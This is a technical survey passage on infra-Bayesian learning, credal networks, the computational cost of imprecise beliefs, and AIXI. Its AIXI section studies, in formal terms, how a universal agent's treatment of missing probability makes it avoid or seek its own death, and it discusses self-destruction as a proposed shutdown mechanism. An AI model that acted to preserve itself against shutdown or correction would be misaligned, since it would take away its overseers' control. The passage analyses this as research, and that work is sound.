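The bounds are still close enough to show when an algorithm's regret can grow no faster than a power of T with exponent below 1. Some algorithm achieves this if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and good enough estimates are available, but none can if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power.

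Appel and Kosoy use the theory to improve two earlier results. For Kosoy's linear equations, regret now grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters instead of its square. For robust decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they prove a regret bound over T episodes of

H√(S³AT), compared with an earlier bound of H²(SAT²)^(1/3),

up to logarithmic factors. One factor of H in the earlier bound comes from a different scale for rewards. After adjusting for it, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T is greater than S⁷A. With ten states and five actions, that is 50 million episodes. The new result is therefore an improvement in the long run but may not help an agent with limited experience, and the algorithm that achieves it is not computationally efficient.

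The proof shows that an agent may need to know only one action for each state and step, and a lower bound on how well that action will turn out. It replaces each full hypothesis with a simpler one that specifies only these and allows anything to happen after any other action. If the full hypothesis is true, so is the simpler one, and an agent with low regret against the simpler hypothesis also has low regret against the full one. The simpler hypotheses are inequalities, so inequalities are learnable at the square-root rate when there are finitely many states and actions.

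### Whether to put a prior over constraints

The regret bounds above hold for each hypothesis separately. Infra-Bayesianism also allows an agent to have a prior over its hypotheses and aim for low regret averaged over that prior. Critics have questioned why it should. If an agent refuses to assign probabilities to the distributions within a credal set, and knows that no hypothesis in its class fully describes the world, then exact probabilities for the sets seem hard to justify.

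Kosoy replies that the prior is optional. An agent can instead seek a bound for every hypothesis, or use a credal set of priors, which includes the single prior and the bound for every hypothesis as special cases. Kosoy also describes where a prior could come from. Suppose we start with a simplicity prior over complete descriptions of the world that are too complex for the agent to use, and replace each description with a manageable constraint that it satisfies. Each constraint inherits the probability of the descriptions it replaces. The agent's hypothesis class then leaves out the complete true description, but probably contains a useful constraint that the true description satisfies.

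The prior weights also let the agent tolerate more regret on complex hypotheses. These usually take longer to learn, so there may be no single regret bound that holds for all of them. If the weighted average regret is 10, for example, the regret against a hypothesis with weight 0.01 can be at most 1,000.

This practical purpose is the better justification, because the weights are hard to interpret as probabilities that the hypotheses are true. Probabilities that add up to one suit hypotheses that exclude each other, but constraints are often compatible. For example, residents may make a fixed average number of leisure trips and also make most of those trips to the beach. In Kosoy's construction, a constraint's weight is the probability of the descriptions it came from, even though other descriptions may satisfy it too.

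### When every informative constraint is false

All these guarantees require the class to contain a true hypothesis. The hypothesis that allows every distribution for every option is always true, but it guarantees little. In the traffic example, if up to one unit of trips may use each road, equal lights guarantee only a total wait of at most 30 seconds, compared with 9 seconds under the informative hypothesis.

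Constraints are easier to satisfy than complete descriptions, but when they are exact equations, a small error is enough to make every informative hypothesis false. Suppose leisure trips average 0.6 in winter and 0.65 in summer. No single average fits both seasons, so all of Kosoy's hypotheses about the city are false, even though they are nearly right. The regret bound then no longer applies, and the algorithm may remove every hypothesis from its confidence set, a case it doesn't cover.

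The agent can protect itself by widening its hypotheses. If it allows for any average between 0.6 and 0.65, the guaranteed wait under equal lights rises only from 9 to about 9.4 seconds. The wider hypothesis is an inequality, so it does not belong to Kosoy's linear family, but Appel and Kosoy's more general method can handle it. They also widen hypotheses when a class is infinite. They cover the class with finitely many slightly widened hypotheses, so that at least one is true whenever the original class contains a true hypothesis. But to protect against errors in the class itself, the agent has to guess how far its hypotheses might be from the truth.

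Some guarantees about forecasts don't require any constraint to be true. Kusum proves that the predictor with a reflective oracle is calibrated on every sequence. For example, if its probability for a 1 is well inside the range from 0.6 to 0.7 infinitely often, then the weighted proportion of 1s among the bits with forecasts in that range approaches the range. The weights are smaller for forecasts near the ends of the range. But calibration is a weak guarantee, since a forecaster that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 is also calibrated on a coin that strictly alternates.

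## What it costs to compute with sets of distributions

The regret bounds for learning constraints count rounds of experience and not computing time. But a bounded agent uses imprecise beliefs because it lacks the resources for exact ones, so it needs to know how much memory and computation it takes to store, update and act on a set of distributions.

### Storing a set by its corners

A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but if it is a polytope (a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners), an agent can store it as a list of those corners. The corners, or extreme points, are the members that are not mixtures of other members. A gamble's lower expectation is the smallest of its expected values at the corners, as with the weather agent's triangle. An agent can also condition the set by conditioning only the corners (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013, *On the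 Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*).

A few simple constraints can produce many corners. If each of 20 outcomes has a probability of at most 0.1, every corner gives ten outcomes 0.1 each and the rest nothing, so there are 184,756 corners. The agent does not have to list them, because linear programming finds the lower expectation efficiently from the constraints, as *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) points out. In this case, the agent only has to give 0.1 to each of the ten outcomes with the lowest payoffs.

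The number of outcomes is a more serious problem. Thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion combinations of values, too many even for a Bayesian to list. A Bayesian network avoids the list by using a graph with arrows to each variable from its parents, the few variables that influence it directly. The agent stores only each variable's probabilities given its parents. If no variable has more than two parents, 120 numbers are enough for all thirty.

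### Credal networks

A credal network replaces each conditional distribution in a Bayesian network with a credal set. To combine these local sets into one joint set, the agent has to decide what independence means when probabilities are imprecise.

An example from Mauá and colleagues amounts to a bet on two coins. Each coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and the bet pays 1 if the coins match. Under strong independence, the tosses are independent at every corner of the joint set, so the lowest probability of a match is 1/2, which occurs when at least one coin is fair. Epistemic irrelevance requires only that the result of one toss not change the *range* of probabilities for the other. It permits the following joint distribution.

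| | Second coin heads | Second coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| First coin heads | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| First coin tails | 3/11 | 3/11 |

If one coin lands heads, the other lands heads with probability 2/5, and if one lands tails, the other lands heads with probability 1/2. Both values are in the permitted range, but the coins match with probability only 5/11.

The choice between these two meanings affects how much computation inference takes. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could also be used to solve, in polynomial time, every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The table gives the results that Mauá and colleagues proved or collected.

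| Shape of the network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states with one observation each, predicting the latest state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree, where each variable has at most one parent | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| At most one path between any two variables | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Several paths between some variables | Harder still | Harder still |

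In the last row, even checking a proposed solution can mean adding up exponentially many cases.

Inference on a tree takes polynomial time with exact probabilities, so its hardness under strong independence comes from the imprecision. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) traces the difficulty to nonlinear optimization. A joint probability is a product of numbers from different local sets, and the worst choice from one set depends on the choices from the others.

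An algorithm called 2U gives exact answers in polynomial time under strong independence if every variable has only two values and there is at most one path between any two variables. Inference on trees becomes hard once variables can have three values. Polynomial-time algorithms can also approximate the answers for networks that are nearly tree-shaped, as long as the number of values per variable stays small.

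The first row of the table covers a common task, in which a robot works out its current position from past sensor readings. Mauá and colleagues prove that strong independence and epistemic irrelevance give the same answer for this task, so the fast algorithm for epistemic irrelevance also works for strong independence. The answers can differ for other questions about the same kind of network. In one example, the lower probability of an observation is 4/7 under strong independence and 13/28 under epistemic irrelevance.

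*Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) presents epistemic irrelevance, which takes less computation than strong independence, as a practical alternative, but warns that its bounds may be too cautious to be useful. The bounds are still safe, because strong independence implies epistemic irrelevance and the wider joint set therefore contains the true distribution whenever the narrower one does.

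### Coherence that an agent can check

An agent can also save computation by relaxing coherence. A coherent agent accepts every gamble that cannot lose, and to find its price for a new gamble, it has to check which combinations of gambles cannot lose. If there are only a few possible outcomes, it can check the payoff in each one. If payoffs depend on continuous quantities, no algorithm can do this check in general, and it is NP-hard even when the payoffs are polynomials.

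Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, therefore require an agent to accept only those gambles that it can efficiently prove cannot lose. One kind of proof writes the payoff as a sum of squares. For example, it is hard to see whether 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴ can be negative, but it equals

(2x² − 2y² + xy)² + (y² + 2xy)²,

so it cannot.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, use another kind of proof, which linear programming can find. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias x, and a bet pays 1 if two tosses match. The bet is worth x² + (1 − x)², which is at least 1/2 for every x. To justify paying a price p, the agent has to write this value minus p as a sum of products of x and 1 − x in which no product has a negative coefficient. With products of two factors, the only way to write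 it is

(1 − p)x² − 2p × x(1 − x) + (1 − p)(1 − x)².

The middle coefficient is negative for any positive p, so the agent will not pay anything. Longer products allow better proofs, which raise the highest price the agent can justify to 4/9 with ten factors and 49/99 with a hundred. This price never exceeds 1/2 because every proof is valid, so limited computation makes the agent too cautious as a buyer but does not make it overpay.

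But the agent may not notice that its own commitments lose money. If it offers to sell the same bet for 0.1, it loses at least 0.4 on average whatever the bias, but the two-factor test does not detect this. A bookmaker with more computing power could exploit the mistake.

Such an agent's prices may not correspond to any set of ordinary probability distributions. A price of 0 for the matching bet would make sense only if two tosses might be certain to differ, which no coin with a fixed bias allows. A distribution over biases can produce this result only if it includes negative probabilities, such as −1/2 for a two-headed coin, −1/2 for a two-tailed coin and 2 for a fair one. Benavoli and colleagues call these quasi-probabilities. They also describe a pair of coins that always land the same way although no common cause can explain it, and they argue that quantum theory is another case of this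 kind of bounded rationality.

### Approximating a set in stages

Some credal sets are round and have infinitely many corners. Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, handle them with domain theory, the mathematics of computing infinite objects through finite approximations. Every closed convex set is the intersection of the polytopes that surround it, so the agent can compute with one surrounding polytope and later replace it with a tighter one. A surrounding polytope contains the whole set, so its lower probabilities are never too high. Edalat and colleagues prove that they converge to the right values as the polytopes shrink to the set. The unfinished approximations of Solomonoff's mixture similarly have a wider core than the mixture itself.

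Edalat and colleagues also apply Bayes' rule to ranges. Suppose that between 1% and 5% of patients have a disease, and that a test is positive for 85% to 95% of those who have it and 1% to 10% of those who do not. After a positive test, the probability of disease lies between 7.9% and 83.3%. A Bayesian who used the midpoint of each range would get 33.6%. The probability rises with the share of patients who have the disease and with the test's true-positive rate, and falls with its false-positive rate. Each end of the range therefore comes from one combination of extreme values, and the calculation needs only two applications of Bayes' rule.

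This shortcut can give too wide a range if the numbers are linked. In another of their examples, the lowest prior for a hypothesis is 0.1. As the lowest probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the highest probability of the evidence if it is false rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The lowest posterior is about 0.29, but an agent that ignored the link and combined 0.7 with 0.25 would get 0.24.

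The convergence theorem gives no bound on how long the agent has to wait, and Edalat and colleagues leave algorithms for credal networks to future work. The number of corners a polytope needs to approximate a round set to a given accuracy also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

An ellipsoid, or stretched ball, takes much less memory. In 100 dimensions, a 100-by-100 table of numbers describes its shape. Kosoy and Pathak use an ellipsoid to solve a version of the robust bandit problem, in which each option has an unknown credal set of outcomes.

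In this version, the options are the points of one ball, the outcomes are the points of another, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the option to the expected outcome. The solutions to these equations must pass well inside the ball of outcomes, not just touch its edge. The learner knows the two balls and the reward function but has to learn the equations.

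Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if it runs in polynomial time and its regret over T rounds is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times T raised to some power below 1. If they required only that regret grow more slowly than T, a learner that needs exponential time could qualify by delaying its long computation until so many rounds had passed that the computation was short by comparison.

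Suppose an option is a single number x between −1 and 1, and each outcome is a pair of numbers. The first number averages x/2, and the adversary controls the second. Kosoy and Pathak combine the number 1, the option and the average outcome into a list, (1, x, y₁, y₂). The equations are linear, so all the lists that satisfy them lie in a flat space through the origin. If the learner observes (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1/2, 0), it can subtract the second list from twice the first to get (1, −1, −1/2, 0). This correctly predicts the outcome of x = −1, an option the learner has never tried. The learner has not discovered that y₂ can vary, but it does not need to know this yet.

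Real observations are noisy, so no average reveals a direction of this space with certainty. The learner uses an ellipsoid, which starts small and grows, to represent what it has found so far. A simple form of the algorithm repeats four steps.

1. For each option, find the lowest reward among the average outcomes that the ellipsoid allows.
2. Pick the option for which this lowest reward is highest. If the ellipsoid allows no outcome at all for some option, pick that option to learn about it.
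3. Play the option for a block of n rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid towards it.

The learner's choice of option is optimistic because the ellipsoid leaves out outcomes that the adversary has not yet produced, so the worst case looks better than it may be. If the average outcome stays inside the ellipsoid, the learner earns about as much as it expected, which is at least about as much as the best option guarantees. If the average falls outside, the learner may have lost up to a full block of reward, but it uses what it learned to stretch the ellipsoid. Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of such blocks grows only with the logarithm of n.

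An average over n rounds has an error of about 1/√n, so the total regret is of order n + T/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best block length is about T^(2/3), which gives a regret of order T^(2/3) as well.

The learner can do better by stopping a block as soon as the outcomes look wrong. Let p measure how far the average outcome lies from the center of the ellipsoid, scaled so that p is 1 on the surface and grows with the square of the distance. The improved algorithm no longer rules out outcomes beyond the surface. It scores each option by the smallest value, over all possible outcomes, of

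reward + λ × p,

where λ is a fixed penalty, and it plays the option with the highest score. After every round it recalculates p for the average outcome of the current block, and it ends the block and updates the ellipsoid once the number of rounds in the block times p reaches 1. If p stays at 0.5, the block ends after two rounds, and if p stays at 0.001, it lasts for 1,000.

Under this rule, a block of n rounds has regret of at most about λ + n/λ, and the number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of T. Total regret is therefore of order λ + T/λ, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Setting λ to √T gives regret of order √T, the best possible rate. If we also ignore constants, regret over a million rounds falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their accumulated notes.

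The learner still has to find the option with the highest score, and computing each score means solving a minimization problem. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the minimization into a maximization, which leaves a single maximization problem with six quadratic constraints in any number of dimensions. An existing algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed. Using balls keeps that number fixed, because a ball needs only one quadratic constraint, whereas a polytope needs a constraint for every side.

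### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak prove that each of the following changes makes the problem NP-hard.

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. A simplex is the shape of the set of all probability distributions over a finite list.
- The options form a polytope, such as a cube, instead of a ball.
- The equations are trilinear, which means that each term multiplies a coordinate of the option, an unknown number and a coordinate of the outcome.

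The proof is easiest to follow when the set of options is a cube. It uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. An option assigns each vertex a number between −1 and 1. The equations fix part of the outcome at a multiple of the differences between neighboring vertices' numbers, and the adversary controls the one remaining coordinate, the reward. The whole outcome has to stay inside a ball, so larger differences leave the adversary less room to lower the reward.

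The best option therefore makes the sum of the squared differences as large as possible. It always lies at a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is −1 or 1. Each edge between the two groups adds 4 to the sum, so finding the best option means finding the maximum cut. For a triangle, the maximum cut has two edges, but for a graph with 50 vertices, the cube has 2⁵⁰ corners to consider.

This problem is hard even for a planner that knows the true hypothesis. We could use a fast learner to solve it by running the learner against a simulated adversary that follows the known hypothesis, then picking one round at random. If the learner's regret is low, the option it chose in that round is probably close to the best.

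A simplex of outcomes is the natural model when the list of outcomes is finite and the equations constrain their probabilities, so this result affects many credal sets. But it applies when the options fill a ball. If there are only a few options, the agent can solve one linear programme for each. If the options form a simplex, the agent needs to consider only its corners, and an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits runs in polynomial time with regret of order √(dT), where d is the number of dimensions.

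The hardness results depend on the standard conjectures about NP-hard problems and concern the worst instances, so typical ones may be easier. They also do not rule out a fast learner that achieves somewhat less than the best guaranteed reward.

Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. Kosoy and Pathak give an example equivalent to this game. Each evening a host invites ten of 100 people, and the reward is the share of the 45 pairs of guests who know each other. Each hypothesis specifies ten people who all know each other and leaves open which other pairs do. A host who knows the true hypothesis invites those ten and gets a reward of 1.

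Now suppose the adversary reveals the same complete list of acquaintances every evening. The host has all the relevant information after the first evening, but still has to find a group of ten who all know each other, out of about 17 trillion possible groups. The host loses at least 1/45 per evening by choosing any other group, so a host with low regret must eventually find one. Finding such a group is the clique problem, which is NP-hard when the numbers of people and guests can grow.

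### Tests of an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent that stores its belief as a finite list of affine measures. These are scaled distributions with added constants, which the theory uses for updating. The list contains only the corners that can determine a lower expectation. Updating never adds corners, but a prior over several sets can. With a prior over ten sets of two corners each, the agent may need a corner for every combination, up to 1,024. If it assigns no probabilities to the ten sets, it needs at most 20.

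They first compared the agent with a Bayesian on four ordinary two-option bandit problems. The infra-Bayesian agent had a single affine measure with the same hypotheses and prior as the Bayesian, so the two agents' results should have matched, and they matched exactly. This test checks the program but does not show any advantage over the Bayesian.

In the next experiment, one option pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change arbitrarily within these ranges every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second option, which earns at least 0.4 per round on average. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesians who were each certain of one pair of probabilities. Some of these Bayesians pick the first option and may average only 0.3. The second option can average at most 0.3 less per round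 than the first, while the first can average up to 0.5 less than the second.

However, Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities would also choose the second option. The experiment shows that the choice of prior matters, but not that a Bayesian must choose badly. It also does not test learning, because the infra-Bayesian agent would keep choosing the second option even if the first had yielded more for a long time.

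The most informative experiment is the trap bandit. One option yields 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. If the world is risky rather than safe, the option that yields 1 more often also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which option yields 1 more often, but not to whether the world is safe or risky.

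The Bayesians in the table always pick the option with the highest expected value. Their priors give a risky world a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. The true share of risky worlds is 99% in the mostly risky setting and 1% in the mostly safe one.

| Setting | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
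| Mostly risky | Bayesian, right prior | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Bayesian, wrong prior | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| Mostly safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| Mostly safe | Bayesian, right prior | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In Thompson sampling, a Bayesian draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts on it. This hardly helps when the prior is wrong: the catastrophe rate is 0.645 and the median regret is 595.2.

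The regret figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance that the trap goes off. Each choice of the trapped option then has an expected loss of 9.6 compared with the other option. A median regret of 9.6 therefore means the infra-Bayesian agent chose the trapped option once, while the Bayesian with the wrong prior chose it about 64 times. That Bayesian had little reason to change its behavior before the first catastrophe, because a round without one is only slightly less likely in a risky world than in a safe one.

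In the mostly safe setting, each choice of the option that is rewarded less often adds 0.4 to regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 therefore means that it chose this option in 99 rounds out of 100. Its caution prevented all catastrophes but led to high regret. A Bayesian that chose the other option in every round would have an average regret of only about 10, even including the 1% of worlds where its regret would be 960.

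The comparison in the mostly risky setting depends heavily on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. With a 1% chance of losing 1,000, a Bayesian that knows which option gives a reward more often will avoid that option if it assigns a risky world a probability above 4%. A Bayesian that started at 50% would need more than 300 rounds without a catastrophe before it took the risk, so over 100 rounds it would behave much like the infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues do not report a Bayesian with such a prior. The infra-Bayesian agent does not need anyone to choose a prior probability for the risky world, but it gives up the gains that a good estimate would bring.

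The experiment also does not test an unrealizable setting, because every agent's hypotheses include an exact description of the true environment. Even the wrong prior, which Aryal and colleagues call misspecified, has a grain of truth, since it gives a risky world a probability of 0.01. The agents differ only in how they weigh the two kinds of world.

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept. It handles only finite sets of outcomes, small hypothesis classes and problems in which actions do not change the agent's situation. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They are working on extending it to problems with several steps, but handling continuous states and large hypothesis classes remains an open problem.

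## AIXI and other universal agents

AIXI is a mathematical model of a Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by extending Solomonoff's theory of prediction to an agent that acts. AIXI is not a bounded agent, because it has unlimited computation. This makes it a useful test case, since none of its difficulties can come from a lack of computing power. Its beliefs are semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than one, so its choices can depend on how the missing probability is interpreted.

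### Every environment as a hypothesis

At each step t, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. An environment ν gives every sequence of percepts a probability for every sequence of actions, and a percept cannot depend on actions that come after it. AIXI's hypothesis class contains all environments whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. Its belief ξ is the average of these environments, with weights w(ν) that favor simple ones, as in Solomonoff's mixture:

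ξ(percepts, given actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts, given actions).

The value of a policy π in an environment ν is the sum, over all steps t and all histories of length t, of

γ_t × r_t × (probability that π and ν together produce the history).

The discount factors γ_t add up to a finite number, so rewards in the distant future count for little. Theorists call the discounted sum of rewards the recursive value because they can also define it one step at a time, as the next reward plus the value of what follows. AIXI is the policy with the highest recursive value in ξ.

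AIXI explores whenever the expected benefit is large enough, without a separate rule for exploration. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second button gives 1 on every press with probability 0.2 and otherwise never gives anything. An agent that maximizes expected total reward should press the first button if it has only one press left. With ten presses left, it should try the second button once and then keep pressing the better one, because this gives an expected total of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.5 = 5.6, compared with 5 from pressing only the first button.

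Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence with the same average, so that a policy's score is its value averaged over all environments, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Neither AIXI nor this measure is computable, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes as the big crux. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines a variant of AIXI called AIQI, whose hypotheses predict the agent's return, or total future reward, instead of its percepts. AIQI averages these predictors with prior weights, much as AIXI averages environments.

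### Missing probability as a risk of death

Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, which causes semimeasure loss. The recursive value includes only rewards that the environment produces, so the lost probability adds nothing to it.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying. An agent chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it can never act again. They prove that every policy keeps the same value if the loss is replaced by an explicit death state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, even though nobody specified that value.

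Because of this equivalence, whether an agent avoids death can depend on the sign of its rewards. Suppose an agent knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain death, which is worth zero. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, the agent seeks death because every alternative is worth less than zero. Shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to reverse the agent's choice. By contrast, when an agent's beliefs are ordinary probability measures, adding a constant to every reward does not affect which policy is best.

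Martin and colleagues suggest that this could serve as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself once it could, and its designers would not have to specify a shutdown condition. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to shut itself down would be hard.

AIXI estimates its risk of death from experience, which is biased because the agent cannot learn from its own death. Suppose one hypothesis gives the agent a 50% chance of dying at each step, and another is identical except that the agent never dies. Each step the agent survives halves the odds of the fatal hypothesis against the safe one. After it survives ten steps, those odds have fallen by a factor of 1,024, even if the fatal hypothesis is true. Martin and colleagues prove that if the environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the risk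 along its own sequence of actions converges to zero, whatever the true risk. An agent that faces a constant 50% risk will almost surely die long before it reaches this limit, so its growing confidence during the early steps matters more.

AIXI's estimate of the probability of death need not fall for actions it avoids. If one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, and surviving the safe action is no evidence that jumping is safe. AIXI therefore becomes certain that it will survive, but not that it would survive any action it could take.

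### Missing probability as ignorance

To give AIXI goals other than reward, Wyeth and Hutter use a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history of actions and percepts. Some hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the designer has to decide how to interpret the missing probability. If it is a chance of death, the designer has to assign utilities to histories that end. If it represents missing forecasts, the designer can use the semimeasure's credal set instead.

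Wyeth and Hutter calculate the expected utility for the credal set with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lower expectation. This gives each history that stops the utility of its worst continuation. Choosing the policy with the highest value is therefore maximin, but the agent is pessimistic only about the lost probability and still averages over its hypotheses.

They prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the recursive value if there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative, and one of them is zero. The worst continuation of a history then gives zero reward forever, which has the same value as no continuation. Leike and Hutter (2015) remark in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that their work does not depend on how one interprets the loss. They use rewards between 0 and 1, and as long as 0 is a possible reward, the two interpretations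 give every policy the same value.

The interpretations can disagree when zero is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 1/2 chance that no percept arrives and the interaction ends. The discount factor at step t is 2^(−t).

Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 reaches the reward at step t with probability 2^(−t). Its recursive value is therefore the sum of 2 × 2^(−t) × 2^(−t) over all steps, which is 2/3, so action 1 is better if the loss is a risk of death.

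Now suppose the loss is ignorance. The interaction breaks off at step t with probability 2^(−t), and the worst possible continuation is a reward of 1 at that step and every later one, which is worth 2^(−(t−1)). Summing the products of these two numbers over all steps gives another 2/3, so action 2 is worth 4/3 and is now better. Wyeth and Hutter state only that the Choquet integral is larger than the recursive value here; the 4/3 comes from summing this series. The preference reverses because, if no reward can be below 1, even the worst continuation is as good as what action 1 provides.

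The same calculation shows the effect of adding a constant to every reward and to both ends of the range of possible rewards. The table gives the value of always choosing each action.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Death: action 1 | Death: action 2 | Ignorance: action 1 | Ignorance: action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2/3 |

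Under the death interpretation, subtracting 1 from every reward reverses the choice, because it makes staying alive less valuable. Under the ignorance interpretation, the shift changes both actions' values by the same amount, so action 2 stays better. In the middle row, where the lowest reward is zero, the two interpretations agree, as Wyeth and Hutter's theorem requires.

The ignorance interpretation depends instead on the list of rewards the agent considers possible. If that list included 0 in the first row, action 2 would be worth only 2/3 again, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0. If it included −10, action 2 would be worth −6. A designer who adds an extreme value to the reward signal as a precaution could therefore change the agent's choices without changing its environment.

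### Values that can only rise

The ignorance interpretation also makes values easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if an environment and a utility function on infinite histories are both lower semicomputable, then the highest Choquet-integral value any policy can achieve in that environment is also lower semicomputable. The same holds for AIXI's mixture.

Suppose the possible rewards are 0 and 1, and a program has produced a few percepts so far. The agent counts the rewards in those percepts and assumes that all later ones will be 0. If the program then produces another percept, the estimate rises or stays the same. In general, extending a history removes some of its possible continuations, so its worst continuation cannot get worse. The agent can therefore approximate the value from below by running the programs for longer, trying more policies, and keeping the best value it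 has found.

This method fails if a history that ends has higher utility than its worst continuation. Suppose the possible rewards are −1 and 0, and the agent interprets the loss as death. A program that has produced nothing so far counts as certain death, which has utility 0. If the program later produces a reward of −1, the estimate has to fall. The agent can therefore approximate the value from above, but in general not from below. If rewards can be positive or negative, the estimate can move in either direction. If the agent instead interpreted the loss as ignorance, it would start by assuming a reward of −1 at every step and raise its estimate whenever a program produced a 0.

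Lower semicomputable values do not make AIXI computable. If the current estimates are 0.6 for one action and 0.5 for another, the second may later exceed the first, and the agent cannot tell how long it must wait to find out.

A best policy may not exist for some utility functions. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent can claim a single reward at any step t, and the reward is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever yields nothing. To exclude such cases, they require the utility function to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change a history's utility only slightly.

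### Which interpretation fits AIXI

The death interpretation is simple and general. For any sequence of death risks, there is a semimeasure that represents it, and the agent can maximize ordinary expected utility over histories that may end. A designer can choose any continuous utility function for these histories, including ones that no Choquet integral can represent.

But a designer can make an agent take account of death without a semimeasure, by adding a death state and choosing its reward explicitly, as Martin and colleagues point out. The agent's attitude to death then no longer depends on where zero lies in the range of rewards. There is also no known strong argument that programs stop where agents tend to die. The ignorance interpretation also makes it less puzzling that the estimated loss fades as AIXI survives, because each new percept rules out the programs that had stopped before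 producing it.

The weakness of the ignorance interpretation is its pessimism, and Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalize the probabilities instead. In the perilous environment, Solomonoff's normalization would ignore the possibility of stopping, so action 2 would yield 2 at every step and be worth 2. This is also action 2's upper expectation over the credal set if no reward can exceed 2. Normalization therefore chooses action 2, as maximin does. If the agent considered a reward of −10 possible, normalization would still choose action 2, but maximin would strongly favor action 1.

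They describe their analysis as exploratory and leave open how to handle a wider class of utility functions, whose values would be even further from computable. Because the loss along AIXI's own path fades in a computable environment, the interpretation matters mostly early on and for actions AIXI rarely tries.

### Priors that ruin AIXI

AIXI's prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, so in these environments AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own actions, but it may never learn to act well. For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the programming language that defines simplicity changes the bound on the total error only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no similar guarantee. Its prior affects its actions, which determine what it observes, so a bad prior can prevent the agent from ever seeing the evidence that would correct that prior.

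Their main example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built from any computable policy, such as always pressing the first button. The prior assigns weight 1/2 to an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. It assigns weight ε/2 to the usual mixture itself.

While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior make the same forecasts, so their relative weights never change. If ε is 0.01, AIXI remains 99% sure that it is in the punishing environment. If values lie between 0 and 1, a deviation is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or slightly less than 0.01, because only the usual mixture offers any reward after a deviation. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it, and so never tests the threat, even if the threat is false.

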